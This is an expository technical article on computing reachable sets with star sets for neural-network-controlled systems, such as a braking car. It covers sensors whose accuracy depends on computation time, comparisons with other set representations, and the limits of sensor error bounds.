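# Computing reachable sets with star sets for neural network control loops whose sensors vary in accuracy

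## The control loop and the question asked of it

In a neural network control loop, a trained neural network controls a physical system. In each cycle, a sensor measures the system's state, the network turns the measurement into a command, and the system moves under that command for a short time. Reachability analysis can prove that such a loop avoids dangerous states. It starts with a set of possible starting states and computes a set that contains every state the loop can reach from them. If the computed set contains no dangerous state, then no run from those starting states reaches one within the cycles the computation covers.

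To compute reachable sets, a computer has to store infinite sets of states and compute how the sensor, the network and the equations of motion transform them. Star sets are one format for storing them. They are polytopes (flat-sided shapes in any number of dimensions) stored as linear images of constrained variables. The computation is harder when the sensor gets more accurate with more time, because the possible measurement error then depends on how long the last command lasted, and the controller sets that duration.

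One example is a car braking for a stationary obstacle, which Tran, Cai and colleagues (2019) trained and analysed in simulation in *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control*. The car is the *plant*, the physical system under control. Its state consists of its distance d to the obstacle and its speed v. Over a time step Δt, the distance shrinks by vΔt and the speed changes by uΔt, where u is the acceleration (negative under braking). The controller is a network with two inputs, hidden layers of 50 and 30 neurons, and one output, the braking force. The hidden neurons are ReLUs, which compute max(0, x). A second small network converts force into acceleration, but the two can be treated as one here. In one simulated run, the controller took over when the car was 97.3 m from the obstacle and travelling at about 92 km/h. After 128 steps of 1/15 s, the car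 stood 1.88 m short of the obstacle.

That controller receives the exact state at fixed intervals. Suppose instead that the car has a camera and a perception program that can stop early with a rough estimate or run longer for a better one. Together they form an *anytime sensor*. Its *error function* P(τ) bounds the error of a reading that took time τ, and it falls as τ grows. τ is also the *update time*, the duration for which the car holds one command (the papers on these loops call it the "update rate"). A more accurate reading therefore makes the car hold each command for longer. At 25 m/s, with an update time of 0.2 s, the car travels five metres under a single command.

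### Safety as a question about sets

The *reachable set* at step i contains every state the loop can be in after i cycles, from any permitted starting state and with any sensor errors within the bound. Let W be the set of unsafe states; for the car, W could be all states with d ≤ 0. The *bounded safety problem* is to decide whether the reachable set intersects W at any step from 1 to k.

The bound k is less restrictive than it looks, because engineers often know that a failure will show up within a finite time if it shows up at all, as Chen and Sankaranarayanan note in their survey *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems*. For the car, full braking from 25 m/s takes about 2 s, or 30 steps, so Tran and colleagues treat 30 as the smallest k worth checking.

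Simulating the loop many times can find a crash, and a crash in an accurate simulation is enough to show that the loop is unsafe. This kind of search is called falsification, and Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, class it among the methods that find bugs but give no guarantee. Simulation can miss a crash because there are infinitely many starting states, the sensor adds a new error at every step, and the dangerous combinations may be rare. Chen and Sankaranarayanan illustrate this with a small system that switches between four modes, each with its own equations of motion. Only 6 of 5000 runs from random starting states ever entered the second mode. They also mention more realistic systems in which nearly 100 million random simulations missed a violation that a more exhaustive method found quite easily.

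The exact reachable set would show whether the loop is safe or unsafe, but finding it usually takes too much computation or is impossible. Most methods instead compute an *over-approximation*, a set that contains every reachable state and may contain others. A method is *sound* if its computed set is guaranteed to include every reachable state. If a sound over-approximation does not intersect W at any step up to k, neither does the true reachable set, which proves safety. If it does intersect W, the overlap may include a reachable state or only unreachable ones, and the computed set alone is not enough to determine which. The verification procedure of Tran and colleagues therefore returns either "safe" or "uncertain", never "unsafe".

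The car example shows how much the surplus in the computed sets can affect the result. For starting distances between 97 and 97.5 m and speeds between 25.2 and 25.5 m/s, older methods based on intervals and on polyhedra produced sets that were too large to be useful for verification after two steps. A tighter method, built on star sets, proved the same car safe for 60 steps from the same starting states. "Safe" here meant that the car always had time left for a full stop, which is stricter than not touching the obstacle. The earlier "uncertain" result therefore came from how the older methods computed the sets and not from a fault in the controller.

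### The loop as three functions

Gupta, Choton and Prabhakar (2024), in *Safety Verification of Closed-loop Control System with Anytime Perception*, gave the anytime loop a formal model, a tuple (F, P, G). For a plant with n state variables and m control inputs:

- F(x, u, τ) is the plant map. It takes a state x, an input u and an update time τ, and returns the state after the plant has run under u for time τ.
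- P(τ) is the error function of the sensor.
- G(x̂) is the controller. It takes a sensed state x̂ and returns two things, the next input G₁(x̂) and the next update time G₂(x̂).

G's second output, which an ordinary controller lacks, is the update time, or how long to apply the chosen action. This time determines how accurate the next reading will be. Gupta and colleagues suggest making it proportional to the distance from W, up to a cap, so that the loop reacts quickly near danger. A side effect is that the readings are least accurate when the car is closest to the obstacle.

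Suppose a step of an execution starts with the car at x = (97 m, 25 m/s), the input at u = −5 m/s², and the update time at τ = 0.2 s. The plant moves to x′ = F(x, u, τ), and the equations above, with τ in place of Δt, put the car at 92 m and 24 m/s. Next the sensor returns some x̂ that differs from x′ by at most P(τ) in each coordinate. Gupta and colleagues use functions of the form P(τ) = c/τ. With c = 0.1, picked here for easy arithmetic, the bound is 0.5, so the sensed distance can be from 91.5 to 92.5 m and the sensed speed from 23.5 to 24.5 m/s. Finally the controller computes (u′, τ′) = G(x̂), and the next step starts from the true state x′ with u′ and τ′. The sensed state x̂ affects the motion only through u′ and τ′.

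In this model, the reading approximates x′, the state at the end of the update time. If the perception program used an image from the start of the period, P(τ) would also have to cover the car's movement since then. The model records states only at the ends of update times, so the states in between go unchecked. Because update times vary, the reachable set at step 10 mixes states from different times. The unchecked states hardly matter for a wall, because a car that has driven into it is still in W at the next check. But a car that covers five metres per step could cross a narrow unsafe strip between checks.

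The worked examples of Gupta and colleagues have linear controllers, where u is a matrix times x̂. *Star-Set Based Efficient Reachable Set Computation* (Gupta and Prabhakar, 2025) uses star sets to extend the analysis to neural network controllers.

### Pushing a set around the loop

Computing reachable sets uses the same three functions as a single execution but applies them to sets of states instead of individual states. The generic algorithm of Gupta and colleagues keeps a set D of triples (x, u, τ), where x is a state and u and τ are the input and update time that will act on it next. Each pass consists of three operations.

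1. Plant: from D, form the set of all pairs (F(x, u, τ), τ).
2. Sensor: from those pairs (x, τ), form the set of all pairs (x, x + α), where no entry of α exceeds P(τ) in size.
3. Controller: from those pairs (x, x̂), form the set of all triples (x, G₁(x̂), G₂(x̂)). This is the new D.

The states x in the new D are the reachable set for that step. If any of them are in W, the algorithm stops. Otherwise it makes another pass, up to a maximum of k passes. Gupta and colleagues prove that the result is the exact reachable set. The algorithm specifies only which sets to compute, so implementing it also requires a data structure on which a computer can carry out the three operations. Polytopes represented by their corners work for simple loops, but the computation required grows steeply with the number of steps.

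The first of these operations keeps τ attached to the new state, even though τ is no longer needed to update the plant, because the sensor's error depends on it. Suppose two copies of the car are both at 97 m and 25 m/s and both braking at 5 m/s², one with an update time of 0.1 s and the other with 0.2 s. The first ends its step at 94.5 m with a possible error of 1 m, the second at 92 m with a possible error of 0.5 m. Without the update times, either state might have come with either time, so a sound method would have to assume the larger error for both. The sensed distance of the second car could then drop to 91 m, when the true limit is 91.5 m. That extra half metre is tolerable, but if another state in the set had an update time of 0.02 s, every state would have to carry an error of 5 m.

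Gupta and colleagues accept this loss in a variant that needs less computation, for loops with varying update times. It stores the update times as one interval, separate from the states and inputs, and applies the error for the shortest time everywhere. On a two-dimensional example, the volume of the computed set grew from about 2.7 × 10³ after the first pass to 3.1 × 10²⁶ after the sixth. They attribute this growth to the over-approximation.

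The second pairing, of true state with sensed state, matters even more. Suppose the set contains a car 20 m from the obstacle at 10 m/s and another 90 m away at 25 m/s, and the controller brakes at 8 m/s² when the sensed distance is below 30 m and coasts otherwise. With a fixed update time of 0.2 s and a small sensor error, the near car stops after about seven metres. If the analysis stores the true states in one set and the commands in another, it loses the record that "coast" belongs to the far car. It must then allow for every combination, including the near car coasting. Because the far car coasts for the next two seconds, the analysis keeps applying that command to the near car as well, and by the end of that time the computed set contains a collision that no execution of the loop produces.

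Both shortcuts are sound because the set of all combinations includes those that occur. But they lose precision, and the loss compounds because each pass starts from the previous pass's inflated set. Tran and colleagues attribute the two-step blow-up of the older methods to the second kind of loss, because those methods could not preserve the link between the car's speed and the braking force the network computed for it. Chen and Sankaranarayanan describe much the same problem in neural network loops generally, and add that the overestimation is worst when the plant is nonlinear or the starting set is large.

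### What no algorithm can do

Even a single pass through the network is hard to analyze in the worst case. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) studied the problem of deciding whether a ReLU network, given linear constraints on its inputs and outputs, has a permitted input whose output satisfies the constraints. This problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case. It is in NP because, once we guess which ReLUs are active, the network becomes linear and a linear program can check whether a suitable input exists. It is NP-hard because a ReLU network can encode any formula in 3SAT, a standard NP-hard problem about true-or-false variables.

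Katz and colleagues had claimed this result earlier, but their proof relied on guessing an input vector without showing that a suitable one of manageable length exists. Sälzer and Lange closed that gap and found that the problem remains hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. They also found that it takes only polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed bound. This helps little with the braking controller, whose 80 hidden ReLUs have up to 2⁸⁰ on-off patterns. However, only a small fraction of these can occur over a narrow set of starting states, and practical methods rely on this.

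Without the bound k, no algorithm can decide, for every loop with a ReLU controller, whether the loop ever reaches a given target set, as Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) proved in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*. A ReLU network can compute one step of a two-counter machine (a primitive computer with a program and two whole-number counters), so the loop can run any such program, and whether a program halts is undecidable. The problem remains undecidable even with a single starting state and a plant that simply adopts the controller's output as its new state, and the network needs only three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers. It is also undecidable for loops with an anytime sensor, because a loop with exact readings and a constant update time is a special case of (F, P, G).

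With k fixed, the problem becomes decidable for many loops. A ReLU network maps a polytope to a finite union of polytopes, and so does a linear plant with a constant update time, so k passes leave finitely many pieces to compare with W, though possibly a great many. When update times vary, the plant map multiplies the state by τ, and the pieces are no longer polytopes. Gupta and colleagues note that, for the plants they consider, algorithms for polynomial equations and inequalities over the real numbers could still compute the exact set, but they judged these algorithms too inefficient and chose to over-approximate.

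## What a star set is and which operations it makes cheap

A star set describes a polytope in two stages. The first stage is a list of m variables, α = (α₁, …, αₘ), that must satisfy linear inequalities Aα ≤ b. These are the *predicate variables*, and the inequalities together form the *predicate*. In the second stage, a centre c and a matrix V turn every permitted α into a state:

x = c + Vα, for all α with Aα ≤ b.

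If the state has n entries, then c has n entries and V has n rows and m columns. The columns of V are the *basis vectors*.

A small star set for the braking car, whose state is its distance and speed, has centre c = (90, 20), basis vectors (2, 0) and (0, 1), and constraints α₁ ≥ 0, α₂ ≥ 0 and α₁ + α₂ ≤ 1. In the form Aα ≤ b, the rows of A are (−1, 0), (0, −1) and (1, 1), and b = (0, 0, 1). The permitted values of α fill a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The corresponding states fill a triangle with corners (90 m, 20 m/s), (92 m, 20 m/s) and (90 m, 21 m/s). Changing the second basis vector to (−1, 1) moves the last corner to (89 m, 21 m/s), which skews the triangle but leaves A and b unchanged. Although c is called the centre, it is a corner of this set, and in general it can lie outside the set.

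The number of variables m can be much smaller than the number of dimensions n. Bak, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*, analysed the ACAS Xu networks, which advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons. Five predicate variables are enough for the input set, and the exact method adds none as the set passes through the network, so a star set for a hidden layer has a V with 50 rows and five columns.

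### From simulations to neural networks

Duggirala and Viswanathan (2016), in *Parsimonious, Simulation based Verification of Linear Systems*, introduced the generalized star set for plants with linear differential equations. Some earlier methods followed every corner of the starting polytope, and a box in n dimensions has 2ⁿ corners. Others simulated the plant from many small neighbourhoods and enlarged each run to cover its surroundings. Duggirala and Viswanathan needed only n + 1 simulations, because solutions of linear equations obey the superposition principle. If ξ(x, t) is the state at time t after a start from x, then

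ξ(c + Σαᵢvᵢ, t) = ξ(c, t) + Σαᵢ(ξ(c + vᵢ, t) − ξ(c, t)).

One run from the centre and one from the tip of each basis vector therefore determine all the other runs. Their example is a car that accelerates at 2 units, starting from position 3 and speed 3, each give or take 1. After two time units, the central run is at position 13 and speed 7. A car that started one unit further along is still one unit ahead of the central run, and a car that started one unit faster is two units ahead and one unit faster. The basis vectors are now (1, 0) and (2, 1), and the constraints −1 ≤ αᵢ ≤ 1 have not changed. The same three runs can be reused for a different starting shape around the same centre by changing only the constraints.

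In this first version, the predicate could be any condition on α, including one that describes a disc or a non-convex set. *HyLAA* (Bak and Duggirala, 2017) used only linear inequalities, so that the analysis could use linear programming (the optimisation of a linear function under linear constraints). HyLAA is a tool for systems that switch between modes with different linear equations, and it cuts a star set at the boundary of a mode. It analysed a 365-dimensional model, made of 13 copies of a helicopter, in under a minute. However, HyLAA checks states only at fixed time steps and ignores floating-point errors, so it proves only that no simulation with that step can fail. *Simulation-Equivalent Reachability of Large Linear Systems with Inputs* (Bak and Duggirala, 2017) then added inputs that can change at every step, and analysed systems with up to 10,914 dimensions. Each step's inputs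 bring new variables, so the paper dropped the original rule that a star set has at most n basis vectors.

In 2019, Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues applied star sets to ReLU networks in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*. Each layer of such a network applies an affine map, multiplying its input by a weight matrix and adding a bias, and then applies its ReLUs. Applying a ReLU to a set of inputs means cutting the set in two and applying another affine map to the negative part. An earlier exact method stored its polytopes as lists of constraints, which made the affine maps slow to compute. The star-based method was more than 70 times faster on the ACAS Xu networks.

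### The operations, worked on one set of cars

Suppose the car starts anywhere between 96 and 98 m from the obstacle, at any speed between 24 and 26 m/s. The star set for these states has c = (97, 25), the identity matrix as V, and two variables with four constraints, −1 ≤ α₁ ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ α₂ ≤ 1. The car brakes at 5 m/s² for an update time of 1 s. Under the simple equations of motion used earlier, its new distance is d − v and its new speed is v − 5.

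An affine map takes x to Wx + w. Since W(c + Vα) + w = (Wc + w) + (WV)α, the image is a star set with centre Wc + w, basis matrix WV, and the same A and b. Here the rows of W are (1, −1) and (0, 1), and w = (0, −5). The new centre is (72, 20) and the new basis vectors are (1, 0) and (−1, 1), so

d = 72 + α₁ − α₂ and v = 20 + α₂.

The square of starting states has become a parallelogram, because the faster cars have come closer to the obstacle. The computation takes one matrix product for the basis and one for the centre. The star set will still have two variables and four constraints after any number of further affine maps. The formula also works when W flattens the set or changes the number of dimensions.

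Now suppose the controller treats cars within 71 m differently, so the analysis has to isolate the part of the set with d ≤ 71. The states with h·x ≤ g form a half-space, and substituting x = c + Vα gives (hV)α ≤ g − h·c. This inequality adds one row to A and one entry to b, and c and V don't change. For the cars, the inequality is 72 + α₁ − α₂ ≤ 71, or α₁ − α₂ ≤ −1. The star set now has five constraints, and its centre, where d = 72, lies outside the set.

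Finding the new bounds on speed and distance takes four linear programs. The lowest speed is the minimum of 20 + α₂ under the five constraints. The cut requires α₂ ≥ α₁ + 1, and α₁ is at least −1, so α₂ is at least 0 and the speed is at least 20 m/s. The point α = (−1, 0) satisfies all five constraints and gives a speed of 20 m/s, so this is the minimum. (A solver can certify its answer similarly, by adding up constraints with suitable weights.) The other three linear programs give a highest speed of 21 m/s and distances from 70 to 71 m. Before the cut, speeds ranged from 19 to 21 m/s, so every car within 71 m is in the faster half of that range.

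Bounding all n coordinates requires solving 2n linear programs, each with all the variables and constraints the star set has accumulated. Solving a linear program takes polynomial time but is still much slower than the other operations.

A star set is empty exactly when no α satisfies Aα ≤ b, which one linear program can check. Its objective can be zero because only the existence of a solution matters. To test safety, we cut the star set with the unsafe set's constraint and check whether the result is empty. For example, to check whether any car can be within 69 m, we add α₁ − α₂ ≤ −3 to the original four constraints. Those four constraints already require α₁ − α₂ ≥ −2, so there is no solution, and no car can be that close. If the unsafe set has several linear constraints, they all go into the same linear program.

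When a solution exists, it also gives a run that reaches the unsafe state. The car at 70 m and 21 m/s has α = (−1, 1). In the original star set, the same α gives the starting state, 96 m and 26 m/s. Bak and Duggirala recover the whole run by putting α into the star set of every earlier step.

The *Minkowski sum* of two sets contains every sum of a point from one and a point from the other. It models effects that do not depend on the state, such as disturbances. For star sets (c, V, Aα ≤ b) and (c′, V′, A′α′ ≤ b′), the sum has centre c + c′ and basis matrix [V V′], and it keeps both lists of constraints, each on its own variables. It therefore has as many variables and constraints as the two sets combined. If a disturbance can shift the distance and the speed by up to 0.1 each, the cut star set of cars grows from two variables and five constraints to four variables and nine constraints.

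These additions accumulate when a new disturbance enters at every step. In an example from Bak and Duggirala, an oscillator with two coordinates receives two uncertain inputs per step. After two steps its star set has six variables and 12 constraints, and after 1000 steps it would have 2002 variables. They note that each step adds only a constant number of non-zero entries to the constraint matrix, so a solver that stores only those entries handles the problem better than its size suggests. They also use the fact that the maximum of a linear function over a Minkowski sum equals the sum of its maxima over the parts. When the unsafe set is a half-space, the analysis can therefore solve a small linear program for each part instead of building the large star set. Loops that feed the result back through a neural network still need the combined set, and long runs eventually require methods for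 replacing large star sets with smaller ones.

The union of two star sets is usually not a star set, and computing their convex hull (the smallest convex set that contains both) takes more computation than the operations above.

### Keeping linear relations between quantities

An analysis loses precision when it stores states and commands in separate sets, as in the example of the near car and the far car. It can avoid this loss by using star sets that express both in terms of the same predicate variables.

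Suppose the controller brakes in proportion to speed, with u = −0.2v, and the car's speed is v = 25 + α, where −1 ≤ α ≤ 1. The command is then u = −5 − 0.2α, with the same α. After one second the speed is v + u = 20 + 0.8α, so its exact range is 19.2 to 20.8 m/s. An analysis that stored only the two ranges would have v between 24 and 26 and u between −5.2 and −4.8. Their Minkowski sum runs from 18.8 to 21.2 m/s, which is 1.5 times as wide, because it includes combinations the controller never produces, such as v = 26 with u = −4.8. After ten steps the exact range is about 0.2 m/s wide, while the range from separate storage is about 12.4 m/s wide.

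The general rule is short. If x = c₁ + V₁α and u = c₂ + V₂α, then for any matrices M and N,

Mx + Nu = (Mc₁ + Nc₂) + (MV₁ + NV₂)α.

The result needs no new variables or constraints, and it contains only combinations of x and u that come from the same α. Much of the precision of star-set analysis for control loops comes from this rule, because a linear plant combines the state and the command in this way.

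A cut on one quantity also restricts every other quantity that depends on the same variables. Restricting the cars to those within 71 m raised the lowest speed from 19 to 20 m/s. The same inequality leaves only α₁ ≤ 0 and α₂ ≥ 0, so these cars started between 96 and 97 m, at 25 m/s or more. Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues use this to trace failures of a neural network back to its inputs. They write the condition for an unsafe output as a condition on α and apply it to the star set of inputs. Doing this for every star set in the exact output gives every input that causes a failure.

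The link lasts only as long as the quantities share their variables. If the analysis replaces the set of commands with its bounding box and gives the box new variables, it again treats the commands as independent of the states. The relation must also be linear, so a command proportional to v² cannot be written exactly as c₂ + V₂α over the variables that describe v.

### Other ways to store a polytope

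A *box* stores a lower and an upper bound for each coordinate, so it can't represent relations between coordinates. A *zonotope* is a star set whose only constraints are −1 ≤ αᵢ ≤ 1. The other two formats in the table store a polytope directly, one as a list of constraints Hx ≤ g on the state and the other as a list of its corners.

| Format | Affine map | Half-space cut | Minkowski sum | Coordinate bounds |
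|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | usually inexact | usually inexact | exact, cheap | stored |
| Zonotope | exact, cheap | usually inexact | exact, adds variables | sums of absolute values |
| Constraint form | exact, can be expensive | exact, one constraint | exact, can be expensive | linear programs |
| Vertex form | exact, one product per corner | exact, can add many corners | exact, can multiply the number of corners | read off the corners |
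| Star set | exact, cheap | exact, one constraint | exact, adds variables and constraints | linear programs |

Zonotopes preserve linear relations between quantities in the same way as star sets, and their bounds are easier to compute because they need no linear program. Coordinate i ranges over cᵢ plus or minus the sum of the absolute values in row i of V. However, *Certified Set Convergence for Piecewise Affine Systems* (2026) points out that zonotopes handle half-space cuts poorly. Every zonotope is symmetric about its centre, so it cannot match the triangle of cars left by the cut at 71 m, and any zonotope that contains this triangle has at least twice its area. A ReLU network can require a cut at every neuron, so this excess can build up quickly.

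The affine map is the difficult operation in constraint form. If W is invertible, it only requires substituting x = W⁻¹(y − w) into the constraints. But a ReLU is not invertible on the part of the set where it sets a coordinate to zero, and neither is a layer with fewer outputs than inputs. Computing the map then requires eliminating variables, which can produce a huge number of constraints. Masara (2023), in *Star Set Based Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*, notes that there is no known polynomial-time algorithm for affine maps of polytopes in this form.

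A star set can compactly store shapes that would need a very long list of corners or of linear constraints. In 20 dimensions, the cube with every |xᵢ| ≤ 1 has 40 constraints but 2²⁰ corners, or about a million. The diamond |x₁| + … + |x₂₀| ≤ 1 has only 40 corners, but describing it with linear constraints on x takes about a million of them. In the cube's star set, c is zero, V is the identity, and the predicate consists of the 40 constraints. In the diamond's star set, the columns of V are the 40 corners and the 40 predicate variables are their weights. The predicate has 41 constraints, which keep each weight non-negative and their sum at most 1.

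The same two constructions turn any bounded polytope in constraint form or vertex form into a star set with almost no computation. A star set with linear constraints is an affine image of a polytope in constraint form, also called an *AH-polytope*. *Linear Encodings for Polytope Containment Problems* (2019) notes that converting an AH-polytope back to constraint form can take exponential time. Star-set methods therefore keep sets in star form throughout and use linear programs to compute the few facts they need, such as the range of a neuron's input.

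### Constrained zonotopes

Control engineers often use *constrained zonotopes*. A constrained zonotope is a zonotope c + Gξ, with every ξᵢ between −1 and 1, whose variables must also satisfy linear equations. Every constrained zonotope is a star set, since an equation is a pair of inequalities. Conversely, a non-empty bounded star set can be rewritten as a constrained zonotope by rescaling its variables and adding a slack variable to each inequality to make it an equation.

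Raghuraman and Koeln (2020), in *Set operations and order reductions for constrained zonotopes*, give the formula for a half-space cut. Applied to the cars, it turns α₁ − α₂ ≤ −1 into

α₁ − α₂ + 0.5s = −1.5, with −1 ≤ s ≤ 1.

At s = −1 the difference α₁ − α₂ is −1, the largest value the cut allows, and at s = 1 it is −2, the smallest value the original square allows. The cut adds one variable and one equation here, whereas a star set needs one inequality and no new variable.

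Constrained zonotopes and bounded star sets with linear constraints therefore describe the same sets, the bounded polytopes. *pycvxset* (2024), on a Python package for computing with convex sets, likewise treats vertex form, constraint form and constrained zonotopes as equivalent. The representations differ in how much computation each operation takes. Because the variables of a constrained zonotope always lie between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic can sometimes show that the set is empty without a linear program. Raghuraman and Koeln describe such a check, whose computation grows with the number of equations times the square of the number of variables. However, according to *Projection-free computation of robust controllable sets with constrained zonotopes* (2024), linear programming can reduce a list of constraints on the state to a standard minimal form, but no comparable reduction is known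 for constrained zonotopes.

Some papers that compare set representations, such as *Constrained Polynomial Zonotopes* (2020), list star sets as non-convex, which fits the original definition because it allows arbitrary predicates. A star set whose predicate uses only linear inequalities is always convex. Unlike a constrained zonotope, it can still be unbounded, and Masara uses this to analyse networks whose inputs have no upper or lower limit.

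## Sensors whose accuracy depends on the time they are given

Vehicles often estimate distances by running large neural networks on camera images or laser scans, and they keep moving while the networks run. An anytime perception program suits both a fast car that may need a rough estimate quickly and a slow car in a busy street that can wait for a better one.

In *Anytime Computation and Control for Autonomous Systems*, Pant, Abbas and colleagues (2021) built a sensor of this kind into a control loop. They obtained a curve of an off-the-shelf perception program's estimation error against its computation time. While the vehicle is moving, their controller uses this curve to set both the command and how long the program may run. It can allow a larger error to get a reading sooner. The design saves energy on computation and still guarantees that the vehicle meets its control objectives. They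 tried it on a six-rotor drone with camera-based state estimation. The (F, P, G) model has the same structure, where P is the curve and G sets the time.

### How a perception program can finish sooner

Some networks have extra output layers partway through, so the program can stop at one of these *early exits* and use the estimate it has. *Controllers for Edge-Cloud Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Zhu, Ganguli and colleagues, describes a car that uses such a network to estimate its distance to pedestrians. The first part of the network runs in the car and quickly produces an uncertain estimate. The rest runs on a remote server and returns a more accurate estimate later. The controller can act on the first estimate and correct its command when the second arrives. In the paper's experiments, this combination gave smaller reachable sets than using only the car's computer or only the server. The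 paper also points out that the most accurate network is not always the safest choice, because its estimate may arrive too late.

Early exits add overhead because each extra output layer takes time to run. Soyyigit, Yao and Yun (2024) argue in *VALO* that this overhead is especially large for networks that detect objects in three dimensions, whose output layers are complex. Switching between networks trained at different resolutions also takes memory and causes a delay. The VALO system, designed for LiDAR (a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses), therefore keeps the network's depth fixed and reduces its input.

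VALO divides a 108 by 108 m square around the vehicle into 18 strips, each 6 m wide. For each scan, it predicts how long the network would take on different numbers of strips, then processes as many as the deadline allows. It starts where it stopped in the previous scan, so every strip is eventually processed. It also skips empty strips at the edges, which saves time without discarding any points. In one example scan, only 8 of the 18 strips contained any points. VALO uses a simple physics model to predict the current positions of objects it detected earlier, and merges these predictions with the new detections.

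Soyyigit and colleagues chose to cut the input because of timings on a Jetson AGX Xavier, a small computer for vehicles and robots. In PointPillars, a detector known for its speed, two-dimensional processing and the output stages take about 79% of the time, so skipping parts of them can save a lot. But CenterPoint, a more accurate detector, spends 41% of its time in an earlier three-dimensional stage, which such skipping doesn't shorten. Removing strips of the input shortens that stage as well as the later ones. VALO also leaves out areas where the network predicts no object, which cuts the input to some of the output layers by a factor of ten with no loss of accuracy. On nuScenes, a large dataset of recorded driving, VALO was more accurate at every deadline than the original detectors and an earlier anytime method.

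VALO must be given its time budget before it starts, which makes it a *contract algorithm*. This is enough for the (F, P, G) model, in which the controller fixes τ before the sensor begins. An interruptible algorithm, which can stop at any moment with its best result so far, is more useful when plans change midway. *Anytime ROS 2* (Teper, Kuhse and colleagues, 2026) shows how to build one in the Robot Operating System 2 (ROS 2), a framework for robot software. The ROS 2 scheduler runs each task to completion, so a request to stop has to wait. In the paper's worked example, a request made at time 1 waits for the running computation and then for another one, and takes effect at time 13. When the computation is split into segments of one time unit, the same request takes effect at time 4. A neural network can be split this way layer by layer, and the paper tests the approach with an object detector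 called AnytimeYOLO and with a path planner.

The remaining delay matters for a safety proof because if the program stops 0.02 s late, the car holds its old command for 0.02 s longer than in the analysis. VALO can also be late, since part of its computation time depends on the shape of the scan. It has a mechanism to recover from wrong time predictions, but a proof would still need a limit on how late the reading can be. An anytime sensor therefore needs worst-case bounds on both its error and its computation time.

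### From measurements to an error function

Engineers can construct P(τ) by running the perception program with several time budgets in places where they know the exact state, and recording the errors. Suppose the largest errors are 0.9 m at 0.1 s, 0.4 m at 0.2 s and 0.25 m at 0.4 s. The curve c/τ bounds all three errors if c is at least the largest product of time and error. The products are 0.09, 0.08 and 0.1, so c = 0.1 m·s is enough. Gupta and colleagues call c/τ a natural choice, but they did not fit it to a sensor. Their two-dimensional example uses 500/τ.

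The formula c/τ also implies that the error falls towards zero as τ grows, but real perception programs stop improving. *GPU Partitioning & Neural Architecture Sizing for Safety-Driven Sensing in Autonomous Systems* (Xu, Hobbs and colleagues) illustrates this with EfficientNet, a family of eight image classifiers. The smallest classifies about 77% of images correctly and the largest about 84%, but the largest needs more than 30 billion arithmetic operations per image, and most of the gain comes from the first few billion. A step function is a more cautious choice than c/τ. With the three measurements above, P would be 0.9 m from 0.1 s up to 0.2 s, 0.4 m from 0.2 s up to 0.4 s, and 0.25 m after that. This assumes that extra time never makes the error larger, but not that the error keeps shrinking between or beyond the measured budgets. A step function works just as well in a set computation,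 which only needs the value of P at a given time.

That value determines a box. For the car at 92 m and 24 m/s with P(τ) = 0.5, the possible readings fill a square of side 1 around the true state, and the true state lies in a square of the same size around any given reading. The model uses one number for every coordinate, even though distance is in metres and speed in metres per second, so the less accurate coordinate sets the bound for both. Xu and colleagues instead give each coordinate its own interval, which makes the box a rectangle and is no harder to compute with.

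### What justifies the bound

In the (F, P, G) model, the reading lies within P(τ) of the true state by definition. A safety proof for the model therefore applies to a real car only if the car's sensor stays within the same bound, and the usual measurements of perception programs don't establish that it does. Detection accuracy is an average over a dataset. A program with a mean error of 0.2 m could be exact in 99 images out of 100 and wrong by 20 m in the other one. If it misses an object, it returns no distance, and no finite P(τ) covers that case. Xu and colleagues use a network's accuracy as a stand-in for its estimation error, which may be good enough for choosing between networks, but a classification accuracy of 84% can't be converted into an error in metres.

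VALO's forecasts can be accurate on average and still have large errors in individual scans. If the deadline allows VALO to process only six of the 18 strips per scan, it processes each strip every third scan. A pedestrian who steps into a strip just after it is processed is absent from the earlier detections, so the forecast cannot include them, and they can remain undetected for two scans.

Using the largest error in the data is better than using the mean, but the worst case can be larger still, and it depends on the conditions. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) simulated a camera-based cruise control in rain and fog, where errors can grow. In one of their scenes, the detector failed to find the vehicle ahead.

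In practice, a worst-case P(τ) is an assumption, perhaps a well-informed one, because it is hard to prove a bound on the perception network's error. Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, doubt that anyone can state what such a proof should show, because nobody can define a lane in terms of pixel values. The proof would also need a model of the images or scans the sensor produces in each state. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, review the options. Physical models of cameras and LiDAR are simple enough to analyse but omit effects such as reflected rays. Learned models that generate realistic images capture more, but they are hard to verify in a loop, and it is unclear how faithful they are.

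### Readings that are out of date

Even a correct bound on the perception error may be a bound on the wrong quantity. A perception program usually works on an image taken when sensing began. By the time it returns an answer, the car has moved. If P(τ) = c/τ bounds the error relative to the old position and the car moves at speed v, the error relative to the new position can be as large as c/τ + vτ. For c = 0.1 m·s and v = 2 m/s, the values are:

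| Sensing time τ | Perception error c/τ | Distance moved 2τ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 2.00 m | 0.10 m | 2.10 m |
| 0.10 s | 1.00 m | 0.20 m | 1.20 m |
| 0.22 s | 0.45 m | 0.44 m | 0.89 m |
| 0.50 s | 0.20 m | 1.00 m | 1.20 m |
| 1.00 s | 0.10 m | 2.00 m | 2.10 m |

More time reduces the total error only up to a point. Setting the derivative −c/τ² + v to zero shows that the total is smallest at τ = √(c/v), about 0.22 s, where it equals 2√(cv), about 0.89 m. At 25 m/s, the best time falls to about 0.06 s and the smallest total rises to about 3.2 m. At that speed, the braking car with τ = 0.2 s would have a total error of 5.5 m, eleven times the 0.5 m given by c/τ alone.

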